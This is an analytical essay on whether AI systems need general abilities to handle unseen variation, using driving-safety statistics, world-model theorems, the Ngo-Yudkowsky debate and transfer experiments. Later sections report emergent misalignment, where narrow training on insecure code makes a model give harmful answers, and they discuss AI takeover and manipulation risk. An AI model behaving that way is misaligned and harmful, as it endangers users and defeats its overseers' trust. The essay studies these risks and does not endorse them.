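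One example of a kind may not be enough to learn a response. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this sort of estimate to conditions for which a system has fewer than some chosen number of examples. Good's formulas allow a similar calculation. Kinds seen exactly r times have a total probability of about (r + 1)nᵣ₊₁/N. If 60 kinds occur twice in the record, kinds seen once make up 2 × 60/10,000, or 1.2%, of future events. Together with the unseen kinds they make up 2.7%, so the car meets a kind of event it has seen at most once about every 3,700 km.

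The estimate requires no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common each one is. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its expected squared error after N events is about 0.61/N in the worst case. For 10,000 events, the typical error is at most about 0.8 percentage points.

It does assume that the record is a random sample of the events the car will meet later. One snowstorm can break this assumption by producing many similar events in a row. A new city breaks it altogether, because the car is sampling from a different population. A record from Marseille can't show how much of what happens in Bergen is missing from it. The share of new kinds could be 1.5% in Marseille and 30% in Bergen.

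The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort events. It approaches 100% if cyclists in red and blue helmets count as different kinds, because almost every event is then unique, and it falls to zero if everything counts as an "obstacle". A sensible rule is to group two events together when the same unchanged solution works for both. The number of kinds then depends on what the system can do, and a system with broader abilities has fewer kinds left to encounter.

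### Why fixing failures one at a time can stall

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary cases. In each, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and engineers fix every problem that turns up in a billion miles of testing. The cases differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
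| Distance between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds met during testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | With luck, none remain | 1.01 million miles |

With 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand fixes make the car barely 1% better. Engineers could use Good's formula to tell whether they face 100 kinds or 100,000. With 100, hardly any would turn up only once, but with 100,000, about 99% of the surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the next would almost certainly be new as well.

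A distribution has a *heavy tail* when very many rare events add up to a substantial total. In the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that such a tail could prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety by test driving and fixing the failures they find. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards might cost too much, even if all the evidence on known hazards is favourable. Both arguments depend on the tail being heavy. Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and in the later essay he still presents the heavy tail as an expectation, not a measurement.

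A commenter on the forum post *What's hard about long tails* objects that a large number of possible failures doesn't make failure likely, so engineers might still produce a superhuman driver by fixing problems one at a time. The number of kinds of failure is harmless if their total probability is low enough, for example if all unsafe surprises together came once in ten billion miles. The variety matters when the total is too high, because it stops engineers from bringing the total down.

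Koopman's calculation also assumes that each fix works for only one kind of surprise. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 equal groups, and a fix for one kind works for its whole group. Testing would then reach about 63% of the groups, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles. With 100 groups, testing would reach almost all of them several times. A general ability to judge grip would be such a fix, because it would help with spilled oil, sand and wet leaves without separate training for each. Whether engineers can handle a heavy tail of rare events therefore depends on how much those events have in common and on whether the system can use what they share.

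### What an agent that copes must have learned

Slippery roads form a group because the same physics governs all of them. Two theorems connect coping with variation to knowledge of such regularities.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) describe an environment as a set of variables that affect one another. For example, cold causes ice and ice causes skids. A distribution shift is an intervention on these variables, such as forcing ice onto the road whatever the temperature. An agent's *regret* is how far its average result falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has low regret under a sufficiently large set of shifts, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices. The model is more accurate when regret is lower, and exact when regret is zero.

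The proof finds the point where the agent changes its decision. Suppose a driver who can't see the road surface must choose between driving fast, which gains 1 on a dry road and loses 3 on ice, and driving slowly, which gains nothing. Driving fast is best when the chance of ice is below 1/4. We then tell the driver that, with probability p, someone has iced the road on purpose, and raise p until the driver slows down. If this happens at p = 1/6, then 1/6 + 5/6 × q = 1/4, where q is the ordinary chance of ice. We can therefore work out that q is 1/10 without the driver stating it. Repeating the test with the temperature forced up to 20 degrees would show whether temperature affects ice.

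The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent does well under interventions on every variable in the environment, including hidden ones, and under random mixtures of interventions.
- At least some shifts change which decision is best.
- The agent's decision does not alter the variables that determine the outcome. This holds for a weather forecaster but not for a driver, whose braking affects the cars behind. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof to such cases.
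- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions.

In the theorem, the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to discover the shift itself needs at least as much knowledge. However, adding a new variable to the environment is not naturally an intervention on the existing ones. The theorem therefore covers new values of existing factors, whether or not the designer listed them, but not factors that were absent from the environment.

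Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered new goals in an unchanging environment. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching a depot, loading a parcel and delivering it, or a choice between such sequences. They assumed that the agent sees the complete state of the environment, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the number of states is finite. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can recover an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices, with

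|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The observer makes the estimate by offering the agent pairs of goals that it can't achieve together and noting which one it pursues. Longer goals and fewer failures make the estimate more accurate.

Suppose a manoeuvre causes a skid 10% of the time, n is 201 and δ is 0.1. The estimate is then within about 3 percentage points of the truth. If the skid happens only once in 10,000 manoeuvres, the error bound is about 0.1 percentage points, ten times the skid's probability. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard without having learned that the skid ever happens, even though such rare events are the ones that matter in a heavy-tailed distribution.

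Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent only partly observes.

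Both theorems concern the information in an agent's choices, not the mechanism that produces them, so neither shows that the agent needs many abilities. A huge table listing the right choice for every shift would contain a causal model in this sense, because an observer could reconstruct one from the entries. But Richens and Everitt also proved a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for any shift of this kind and any goal that depends on the variables in the model. One shared model could therefore replace a very large number of separate solutions.

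The model would not be enough, because a driver also has to recognise which shift has occurred and work out how to respond. The theorems are therefore most compatible with a fairly small number of general abilities that draw on one model, though they don't prove that a successful agent must have this design. Success with new goals also doesn't guarantee success in new places. For example, a taxi driver who can reach any address in Lyon might still struggle in Oslo. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

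### Enough responses, and a way to choose among them

The law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s, is about actions rather than knowledge. Suppose a controller faces D disturbances and has R responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. The controller can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With 12 disturbances and 4 responses, at least 3 outcomes are possible. To keep the outcome the same every time, the controller needs 12 responses.

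The law concerns the number of responses, and a single ability can produce many of them, so it doesn't show that a broad family of abilities is needed. A driver can press a brake pedal with hundreds of different pressures, for example, and a single rule can choose among them. The law's condition also fails whenever one response has the same result for several disturbances. Stopping in time prevents a collision whether the obstacle is a deer, a fallen tree or a sofa.

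Ashby and Roger Conant published a related theorem in 1970, often summed up as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and Everitt point out that it proves only that some optimal regulator always responds in the same way to a given state of the system, which allows a regulator that does the same thing in every state.

An agent that has the right response available also needs to know when the situation calls for it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a map or look through the enclosure windows. Looking succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo. The map succeeds every time in the zoos where the robot trained, so training favours the map. If the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better to look.

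The map contains all the information the robot needs, but with limited training, the robot is uncertain how to read it. Ghosh and colleagues treat the robot as if it were in one of several possible environments without knowing which. The result of each action is then evidence about the environment, and the best policy generally uses this evidence to adjust what the robot does next.

They demonstrated this with pictures of clothing. An agent had to name the item and could keep guessing, but lost a point for each wrong guess. Standard reinforcement learning produced an agent that kept giving the same wrong answer when it got a new picture wrong. A version that moved on to its next most likely answer after a wrong guess scored better on new pictures, although the two did equally well in training.

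A driver who doesn't know whether the road ahead is icy faces a similar problem. Suppose ice and dry asphalt are equally likely, and the losses from each strategy are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Strategy | Cost if dry | Cost if icy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed throughout | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Low speed throughout | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Test the brakes gently, then choose a speed | 1 | 11 | 6 |

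Testing the brakes is the best strategy for a driver who doesn't know the surface, even though it adds a penalty of 1 in either case and so is never best for a driver who does. Ghosh and colleagues proved that, more generally, the best action under uncertainty can be suboptimal in every environment the agent might be in. A learner that practises only under known conditions would have no reason to learn such an action.

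Adaptation is unnecessary if a single policy is best in every possible environment. Being best in most of them is not enough, because the policy may do terribly in the rest. Driving at normal speed would still be a poor choice if 90% of roads were dry, because its average penalty would be 10, compared with 2 for testing.

These results favour the abilities to notice that something is unusual, test it safely and revise the plan. These abilities can help with a factor nobody listed, because they don't depend on knowing in advance what it is. This is the best reason to think that unknown variation calls for general abilities and not just more solutions. It applies when the agent has time to learn something useful before it must commit itself.

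### When something narrower is enough

*Feedback control* copes with many disturbances without identifying them. Cruise control measures the difference between the car's actual and desired speeds and adjusts the throttle to reduce it. If the correction is K times the remaining error, a hill that would slow the car by 20 km/h slows it by only 20/(1 + K) km/h, which is 2 km/h when K is 9. The same correction reduces the effect of a headwind or a trailer, even if the designers never considered either.

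Feedback is sufficient when the system can measure the error and correct it in the right direction before it causes harm. Feedback from a collision comes too late to prevent it. Feedback also needs a target, and cruise control holds its set speed whether or not that speed is safe. Richens and colleagues proved something similar about agents whose goals must come true immediately after their next action. Such an agent can be optimal even though nothing about how likely each action is to lead to each state can be inferred from its choices. A model is required only for goals that take several steps.

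*Ignoring a factor* is enough when the best action is the same for all its values. The causal model in Richens and Everitt's theorem includes only variables that affect the agent's result, so if paint colour doesn't affect the result, an agent can cope with any colour without learning about paint. Getting a trained system to ignore irrelevant factors is difficult. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included no rain or construction zones. The colour of a person's clothing doesn't affect whether a car should brake for them. Engineers can remove such a dependence once they know about it, but if they haven't listed the factor, they may discover the dependence only when the system fails.

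*Very wide training data* makes broad abilities unnecessary if the data cover almost everything the system will meet and the remainder does little harm. Good's formula can help check the coverage, provided the system stays in the population the data came from. It can't check the harm, because a kind of event that occurs in one in a million cases may be fatal. Wide data can also produce general abilities instead of replacing them. The taxi model trained on random walks coped with detours on which the models trained on shortest paths usually failed, although the street map researchers reconstructed from its routes was badly wrong.

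*Restricting the environment* reduces the variation a system has to cope with. It works even for factors the designers never thought of, as long as they control what gets in. A fence around a factory robot, for example, keeps out children and dogs whether or not the designers considered them. Operating limits for automated cars apply the same idea with less control, since a company can choose sunny streets but can't stop someone from spilling oil on them.

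*Stopping or asking for help* is a single response to many kinds of surprise. In a design that Koopman describes, a complex system drives and a much simpler one checks whether the car is still within limits that engineers know to be safe. If the car leaves them, the checker triggers a safe response. The engineers can keep the checker simple by making the limits narrower than necessary, but the car will then sometimes stop needlessly. In the example with 10,000 events, a car that stopped for every unseen kind of event would stop about every 6,700 km, which passengers might well accept.

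This approach makes a broad family of abilities unnecessary when stopping is safe and the system can recognise that it should stop. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and a car that stops in the fast lane may be in more danger. Recognising when to stop is also difficult because, as Koopman notes, machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations missing from their training. A system that asks a person for help must likewise recognise when it needs help, and the person needs enough information, time and control to act. If these conditions are met, the system can manage with narrower abilities because the person supplies the broader ones.

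## Does skill at one task bring skill at distant tasks with it?

If training for one task also prepares a learner for others, the learner can acquire a broad family of abilities without practising each one. Training carries over between similar tasks, such as using two different text editors. In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether it also carries over between tasks as different as proving theorems and influencing people. They cared about the answer because of safety. If it does, a company that trains an AI system to do mathematics may unintentionally make it good at manipulating people.

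### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any of his points the main one, because what he stresses in a conversation depends on what the other person doubts. He made the following points to Ngo at different moments, not as a single chain of reasoning:

1. Some problems are hard because they contain many subproblems. An easy way to solve them all is to use patterns that overlap, so that what works on one subproblem also works on others. Many ways of searching will come across such patterns before they find a separate solution for each subproblem.
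2. In humans, such patterns reached very far. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same genes later built nuclear power plants. People have a part of the brain for vision and none for designing cars, yet they design cars.
3. The patterns can reach so far because they are simple. The human brain is large, but whatever makes its behaviour coherent is much smaller, and a very simple pattern can generalise across weak similarities.
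4. People who don't know what it takes to prove a theorem will imagine that this ability is more separate from others than it is. If they knew how mathematicians reuse their reasoning about handaxes and other people, they would find it more plausible that theorem-proving generalises to those things.
5. If systems that grow out of current AI methods can become sufficiently superhuman at some task, they are very liable to generalise to taking over the world. How fast this happens depends on the task.

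He thought some distant tasks were closer than others. He accepted that a system might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by memorising a vast number of shallow patterns, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Science worried him more, because scientists have to form hypotheses about the real world and often have to plan experiments, which means choosing actions for their effects.

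Not knowing how abilities work can make us overestimate their overlap as well as underestimate it, which weakens the point about ignorance. Ngo replied that we tend to lump different human abilities together as long as we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing of eyes and ears would expect any thinking being to have both sight and hearing. Only a description of the shared patterns could settle which error we are making. Yudkowsky said he had had little luck explaining these patterns and that people might need exercises to see them. In a later exchange, he also declined to list what current systems lacked, because he thought publishing a correct list would do harm.

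Human progress from handaxes to reactors is good evidence that one learner can master very distant tasks, but it doesn't show that mastering one of them brings the others with it. Someone who can chip a handaxe still needs years of study to build a reactor. Our ancestors passed on an ability to learn, which each engineer still had to apply to physics. Thorndike's experiments did test whether skill at one task carries over to others, and their results were much less impressive. Practice at judging the areas of some shapes helped less with other shapes.

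### Ngo's replies

Ngo thought that a system could understand the world much better than people do while pursuing goals much less. He argued that a system that learns mainly by making predictions would, by default, lack much of the mental machinery that people use to get what they want. He cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but was not very good at pursuing goals. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 relied on many shallow patterns it had memorised, so its lack of goals told us little about a system with deep ones. Ngo later rejected this sharp division between shallow and deep patterns. He argued that a system has to understand patterns more abstractly to memorise more of them, so there is a continuous range from memorising to general intelligence. He admitted that he had moved towards this view only after seeing what such models could do.

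Evolution and the training of neural networks differ in ways that may affect how general the resulting abilities are. Genes can't hold everything parents know, so each child has to learn about the world afresh, which favours a general ability to learn. Neural networks don't have this bottleneck. Our ancestors also spent much more time surviving among rivals than doing science, so Ngo expected it to be easier to build an AI system with Einstein's ability in science than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky accepted these differences and broadly agreed with the conclusion, but he warned that anyone who doesn't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how far one can develop without the other.

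Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to a measurable disagreement when they discussed memory. Ngo imagined a system trained on experiments that last hours or days. It might excel at those but forget what it was doing when left to run for a month, because it had never needed long-term memory. Yudkowsky recalled a network that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens and then worked with about 4,000. This tenfold increase in length did not surprise Ngo, but he said a hundredfold increase would surprise him a little.

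Ngo suggested that human goal-seeking works in the modern world either because people can reflect on how they pursue goals or because the modern environment is strongly similar to the ancestral one. Yudkowsky rejected both explanations and said that simple patterns can generalise across weak similarities. Neither of them measured how similar the two environments are, so the exchange doesn't settle the question.

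Ngo also cited chimpanzees in support of his view. Their brains are so similar to ours, and the two lines separated so recently, that he doubted whether humans have a fundamentally new way of thinking. He suggested that chimpanzees have considerable general intelligence, but that evolution never directed it towards skills such as technology, which are useful only where a culture preserves inventions. If he is right, general intelligence does not by itself bring a wide range of skills. Beth Barnes, another participant, questioned the comparison because predicting the world and influencing it may have much more in common than living among chimpanzees and doing science.

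Ngo's other evidence was that AI systems had repeatedly succeeded without the generality that people expected them to need. The programs that beat the best players at chess and Go could do nothing else, and neither could the systems for StarCraft and protein folding. He expected the same pattern to hold for superhuman theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of science. These cases show that narrow training can be enough for tasks that people find very hard, but they are weaker evidence that it is enough for tasks with a lot of unknown variation.

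### Many skills, or a single core?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated with Yudkowsky whether a single AI system could suddenly outstrip the rest of the world (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Hanson found it plausible that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Douglas Lenat had drawn this lesson from his own work before he started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson also compared a mind to a city, which works well because people have got many details right, not because someone has discovered a grand theory of cities. He thought that minds, too, improve best by gradual changes to parts that depend on one another.

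If this is correct, skill in a new field comes mostly from knowledge of that field. Yudkowsky later summarised Hanson's view as expecting AI systems to need training in many specific domains, without generalising between them. Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as strong evidence against that view, because a fairly simple design had generalised more widely than even he had argued for. GPT-3 does make it hard to maintain that each field needs its own design, but it is much weaker evidence against the importance of knowledge, because it had learned from an enormous amount of text on almost every subject. Hanson's comparison with a city doesn't imply separate skills either, because if the parts of a mind depend on one another, a change made for one task can affect many others.

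In the essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis takes nearly the opposite view, that general intelligence is all-or-nothing. He compares it to Turing-completeness in computers. A Turing-complete machine can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, and extra speed can't make up for falling just short of this. Ruthenis thinks human thought has crossed a similar threshold, because people can model any system that mathematics can describe, using pen and paper if necessary. On his view, a system past the threshold that was brilliant at engineering would also be able to scheme.

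But a computer that can run any program still can't play chess until somebody writes a chess program. Similarly, a mind that could in principle represent any problem might still need years to learn how to solve a particular one. Ruthenis partly allows for this, since he expects that the general component may at first be weak, seldom used and often overridden by habits.

This makes his claim difficult to test. He describes language models as huge collections of ready-made modules with no general component. If a model reads that an invented word stands for −1 and then correctly adds 3 to it, he thinks it has merely filled a slot in a module for variables. He concedes that observers can hardly distinguish such a collection from a weak general intelligence by its behaviour. Failure at a distant task would then be no evidence against a general core, and success might come from another module.

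*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes generality as a matter of degree. Its example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. A variant of AlphaGo's algorithm broke records in chess and did very well at Atari video games, whereas Deep Blue, the earlier chess champion, could not even play draughts. The learning method carried over from Go to chess, but it still had to learn chess. Human history shows the same kind of generality, and Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly recommend judging generality by how much a system can learn, not by how much it knows.

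### From a blue car to a distant task

The example of the red and blue cars shows that a system can have an ability nobody trained it for, but in that example every correct action stays the same. Distant tasks differ in many respects at once, and we can't infer that skill carries over to them simply by adding up small steps.

Suppose that twenty small changes turn one task into a very different one, and that skill might decline along the way in either of two patterns (the numbers are invented). In the first, each change removes a tenth of the remaining skill, so 90% is left after one change and 12% after twenty. In the second, half of the skill is a simple core that no change affects, and each change removes a tenth of what remains of the other half, so 95% is left after one change and 56% after twenty. The two patterns differ greatly on distant tasks, but tests on neighbouring tasks would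 hardly distinguish them. Yudkowsky's claim about simple patterns amounts to saying that such a core exists and is large, which examples as close as two colours of paint can't show.

Better evidence would come from a system trained on one of the distant tasks but never on the other. Researchers would compare its performance on the untrained task with that of a system given an equal amount of unrelated training. They would also look for a component that the system uses for both tasks and check that disabling it harms performance on both, as Merullo and colleagues did on a small scale for a component in one of their two language tasks. The comparison is difficult with today's language models because they have already trained on text about persuasion, planning and nearly everything else before anyone trains them on mathematics. Mathematical training may therefore only bring out an ability that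 the earlier training produced.

A test must also distinguish a system that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't use it. Yudkowsky said that developers could try to build a system that is able to drive blue cars but refuses to, but that they could not build one that drives red cars very well and has no ability to drive blue ones. He later qualified this, saying that the second system may be possible in principle but isn't what ordinary training would find first. Neither system would drive a blue car, so observing them on the road wouldn't distinguish them. A little further training can, because a system that already has the ability should need far fewer examples than a beginner.

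Ngo's suggestion of a system that understands much and pursues little could mean a system with no inclination to act, or one that can't carry out a long plan. Yudkowsky discussed a planner that considers only imaginary situations. If someone describes the actual world to it as though it were imaginary, it will produce a plan that works in the actual world. He granted that such a planner might be somewhat safer, but its planning ability would be intact. This is a good reply if Ngo's system merely lacks the inclination to act. It doesn't affect Ngo's example of the system that loses track of its work after a few days, because that system never acquired the ability to carry out a long plan.

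### What does training on mathematics improve?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 language models trained to reason. Most of those that were good at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields. Gains carried over consistently better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate written solutions. Because the models also differed in size, design and data, the researchers ran a controlled experiment with a single 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

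They trained copies of it on the same mathematical problems. Two copies learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, one with the larger model's long reasoning and one without, and a third received rewards for correct answers. The table gives average scores on four tests in each group. "Other reasoning" covers science, programming, medicine and planning, and "non-reasoning" covers tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation.

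| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other reasoning, without the planning test | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 36.6 | 45.7 |
| Imitation, with long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 37.5 | 21.1 |
| Imitation, without long reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 35.7 | 29.0 |
| Rewards | 53.8 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 53.2 |

(The averages come from the individual scores. For the model trained with rewards, Huan and colleagues print an average of 60.0 for other reasoning, which its four scores don't support.)

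The planning test distorts the overall results. The untrained model scored 10.7 on it, and all three trained models scored between 65 and 70, including the one whose mathematics had hardly improved. Such similar gains suggest that the untrained model lacked something simple, perhaps the habit of answering in the required form. With this test excluded, training by imitation barely improved other reasoning, while training with rewards improved it by between nine and ten points.

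The planning test also affects Huan and colleagues' measure of transfer, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. On this measure, the model that imitated solutions without long reasoning scores 741.5% for other reasoning, nearly ten times as much as the model trained with rewards. The score is so high because the imitating model had a huge relative gain in planning and a tiny one in mathematics.

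Even when the model was trained with rewards, the gains shrank as the tasks became less like mathematics. Scores rose by about 26 points in mathematics and by less than 8 in non-reasoning tasks. More than half of that smaller gain came from a single test of conversational question answering. The score for following instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. Training by imitation lowered it to about 42, so a model can improve greatly at mathematics while becoming much worse at following instructions.

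Part of the advantage of training with rewards is probably that it does less damage. Huan and colleagues compared each model's internal activity before and after training, and on mathematical problems the activity shifted by 8.5 units with rewards and by about 20 with imitation. Rewards mostly made the models more inclined to use logical words such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation also affected many words irrelevant to the task. A habit of stopping to check a step would be useful in programming as well as in mathematics, which may explain why the programming score rose from 29.7 to 40.6.

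These results give Yudkowsky modest support, since practice in mathematics improved some abilities outside it. They give somewhat stronger support to Ngo's view that the way a system is trained determines what else it learns, because the same problems had opposite effects on non-reasoning tasks under the two training methods. They don't cover the pair of tasks the two men disagreed about, since none of the tests measured influence over people. The model had also been trained on a wide range of text before the experiment began.

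### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Training on a narrow task can also give a model a general tendency. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model further trained on a narrow task can behave badly in response to unrelated questions, an effect researchers now call *emergent misalignment*. For example, training a model to write insecure code can lead it to give harmful answers in ordinary conversation.

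Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven, since some questions bring out much worse behaviour than others. In one case, they tried to avoid it by varying the training schedule. If a narrow solution were as easy to find as a broad one, some schedules should have produced a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example of such a model. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that training tends to find shared patterns before separate solutions, though a failed search in one case can't show that training could never find a narrow solution.

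Zhang and colleagues found similar evidence in the models' internal activity. Between the original and the retrained model, the changes in activity on training questions overlapped to a moderate or high degree with those on unrelated test questions. The researchers could also predict how well the retrained model would behave on a test question from the activity that question produced before the narrow training. This suggests that the uneven spread of the change depends partly on connections the model had already formed.

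This is the best evidence here that a small amount of training can have distant effects, but it concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A model that gives harmful advice after the extra training probably knew enough to give it before. The finding is therefore fairly strong support for Yudkowsky's view that training readily produces broad changes, but hardly any support for the claim that skill at theorems brings skill at manipulation. It is also a problem for anyone relying on a system not to use a dangerous ability it has, since training on something unrelated may make the system start using it.

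### Uneven abilities

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman ability in some fields with subhuman ability in others, and to make surprising mistakes even in fields where they excel. If all abilities depended mainly on one core, we might instead expect a system that is excellent at one thing to be at least decent at others. Their argument is philosophical and does not survey current models. The experiment by Huan and colleagues provides a small-scale, measured example. The model that imitated long reasoning scored 85.0 on one set of mathematical problems but 2.3 on a test of factual reliability, down from 35.7 before the training.

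Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. It comes in degrees, but they deny that a single number can express it without arbitrary choices. One such choice is how much weight to give each task, since nothing about the systems being compared determines the weights. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in conversation, and another scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, the second has the higher average, 65 to 60. If mathematics counts three times as much as conversation, the first has the higher average, 75 to 62.5.

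Uneven abilities are evidence for Hanson and Ngo's view over the idea that great skill in one field guarantees skill in the rest, but the evidence is weak because a shared core could produce the same unevenness. For example, two students with equally good general reasoning will get very different marks in law if only one of them has studied it. Ruthenis can also reply that present systems don't have a general core yet. The evidence against a core would be stronger if abilities stayed separate even when a system had plenty of opportunity to learn in each field.

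A surprising failure doesn't prove that a system is weak in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans also have blind spots, since we can't work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads and are poor at reasoning about abstract propositions. An excellent result on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assumptions about other kinds of ability either. A high IQ score may go together with other abilities in people, but a language model can earn the same score without them. To find out whether a theorem-proving system can manipulate people, its developers have to test it on persuasion, and repeat the test after some training in persuasion in case it has the ability but doesn't use it.

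## What carries over to unseen roads in driving simulators?

Driving simulators let researchers study transfer under better control than they could in theorem-proving or persuasion. They can train a driving system on some roads, test it on others and know exactly what changed. They can also let it crash thousands of times.

### The parts of a left turn

In *Identifying Sensory Processing Requirements for an On-Road Driving Application of 4D/RCS*, a 2006 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Horst, Barbera and colleagues divide driving into levels. The top level chooses a route. The next turns the route into instructions such as "turn left onto this road", and the one below selects a behaviour, such as passing the vehicle in front. Lower levels follow or change lanes, trace a short path, and finally work the steering, throttle and brake.

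At each level, a table of if-then rules, much like Singley and Anderson's production rules, determines the next command. For example, the car moves to the left lane if conditions are good for passing, and returns once it has cleared the other vehicle and has enough room. Conditions are good only if passing is legal, the weather allows it, and the traffic in front, behind and in the oncoming lane leaves enough space. Whether passing is legal depends on nine further conditions, including that there is no railway crossing within the passing distance.

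Several tasks use the same command to follow a lane. The level that carries it out receives only three values about an object ahead: whether the car may drive over it, how much clearance to leave, and how fast the car may safely pass. Because this level doesn't receive the type of object, avoiding a pothole and avoiding a cyclist are the same subproblem for it. An object that nobody had listed would also pose the same subproblem if the level above could supply the three values.

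In a country that drives on the right, an unprotected left turn means crossing the oncoming lane without a green arrow to signal that oncoming traffic is stopped. Engineers commonly divide the task into perception, prediction, planning and control. The entries below are based on what each stage does, not on experiments.

| Stage of the turn | New road layout | Fog or darkness | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|
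| Perception: find the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians | Different lanes and blocked views | Same objects, harder to detect | Grip to estimate as well |
| Prediction: work out where everyone will be | New places that vehicles can come from | Others may notice the car later | Others need longer to stop |
| Planning: choose a path and a gap | New path, same rule for choosing a gap | Larger margin for undetected vehicles | Same rule, longer gap |
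| Control: steer, accelerate and brake | New curve to follow | Almost no change | The same inputs move the car differently |

Suppose the car has to travel 12 metres from a standstill to clear the oncoming lane. At 1.65 metres per second squared, which Horst and colleagues assume is a comfortable acceleration, this takes 3.8 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 53 metres in that time, so the gap must be longer than that. If ice halves the acceleration, the turn takes 5.4 seconds and the gap must be longer than 75 metres. A driver that knows how fast it can accelerate can use the same rule on both surfaces. One that has memorised a gap of 60 metres will cause a collision on ice unless the other car brakes.

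Horst and colleagues argued that designers must work out all this knowledge in advance, and that learning algorithms would require designers to understand the task in even more detail. Researchers have since trained drivers without tables of rules, using only rewards and penalties for what happens on the road.

### Roads made from blocks

Li, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, tested whether drivers trained in this way can handle roads they have never seen. Their simulator, PGDrive, assembles maps from seven kinds of block: straight roads, curves, ramps, forks, roundabouts, T-junctions and crossroads. It picks a block at random, sets details such as its curvature, and attaches it to an open end of the road. If the new block would overlap an existing one, the simulator tries another. After too many failures, it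 removes the previous block and continues from there.

The researchers trained drivers on seven sets of between one and 1,000 maps, and tested them all on the same separate set. Drivers trained on one map did far worse on the new maps than on their own. With more training maps, drivers reached their destinations more often on the new maps, and crashed and left the road less. Their performance on the training maps fell, which narrowed the gap further. As with the taxi routes, drivers could rely less on memorising when their training was more varied.

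Li and colleagues also compared learning the blocks separately and in combination. One driver trained on 300 maps of one block each and another on 100 maps of three blocks each, so both had 300 blocks to practise on. Each mastered its own training maps, but the second did better on new maps of three blocks. This resembles the language models that became good at single operations but failed at long sequences of them. How a car leaves a curve determines its speed and position at the roundabout that follows, and the first driver never had to deal with this in training. The second driver also had the advantage of training on maps as long as the test maps.

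Varying the traffic during training also helped. One driver trained with one vehicle per 100 metres of lane, while another trained with densities from zero to four times that. The second did better at every density tested, including five and six times the first driver's training density, which neither had trained on.

Drivers needed varied training maps to be safe as much as they did to succeed. In an experiment with obstacles on the road, drivers trained on few maps crashed rarely in training but often on new maps. The researchers compared a fixed penalty for crashing with one that rises automatically whenever crashes exceed a set limit. The adjustable penalty roughly halved crashes on new maps, but drivers still needed many training maps to become safe.

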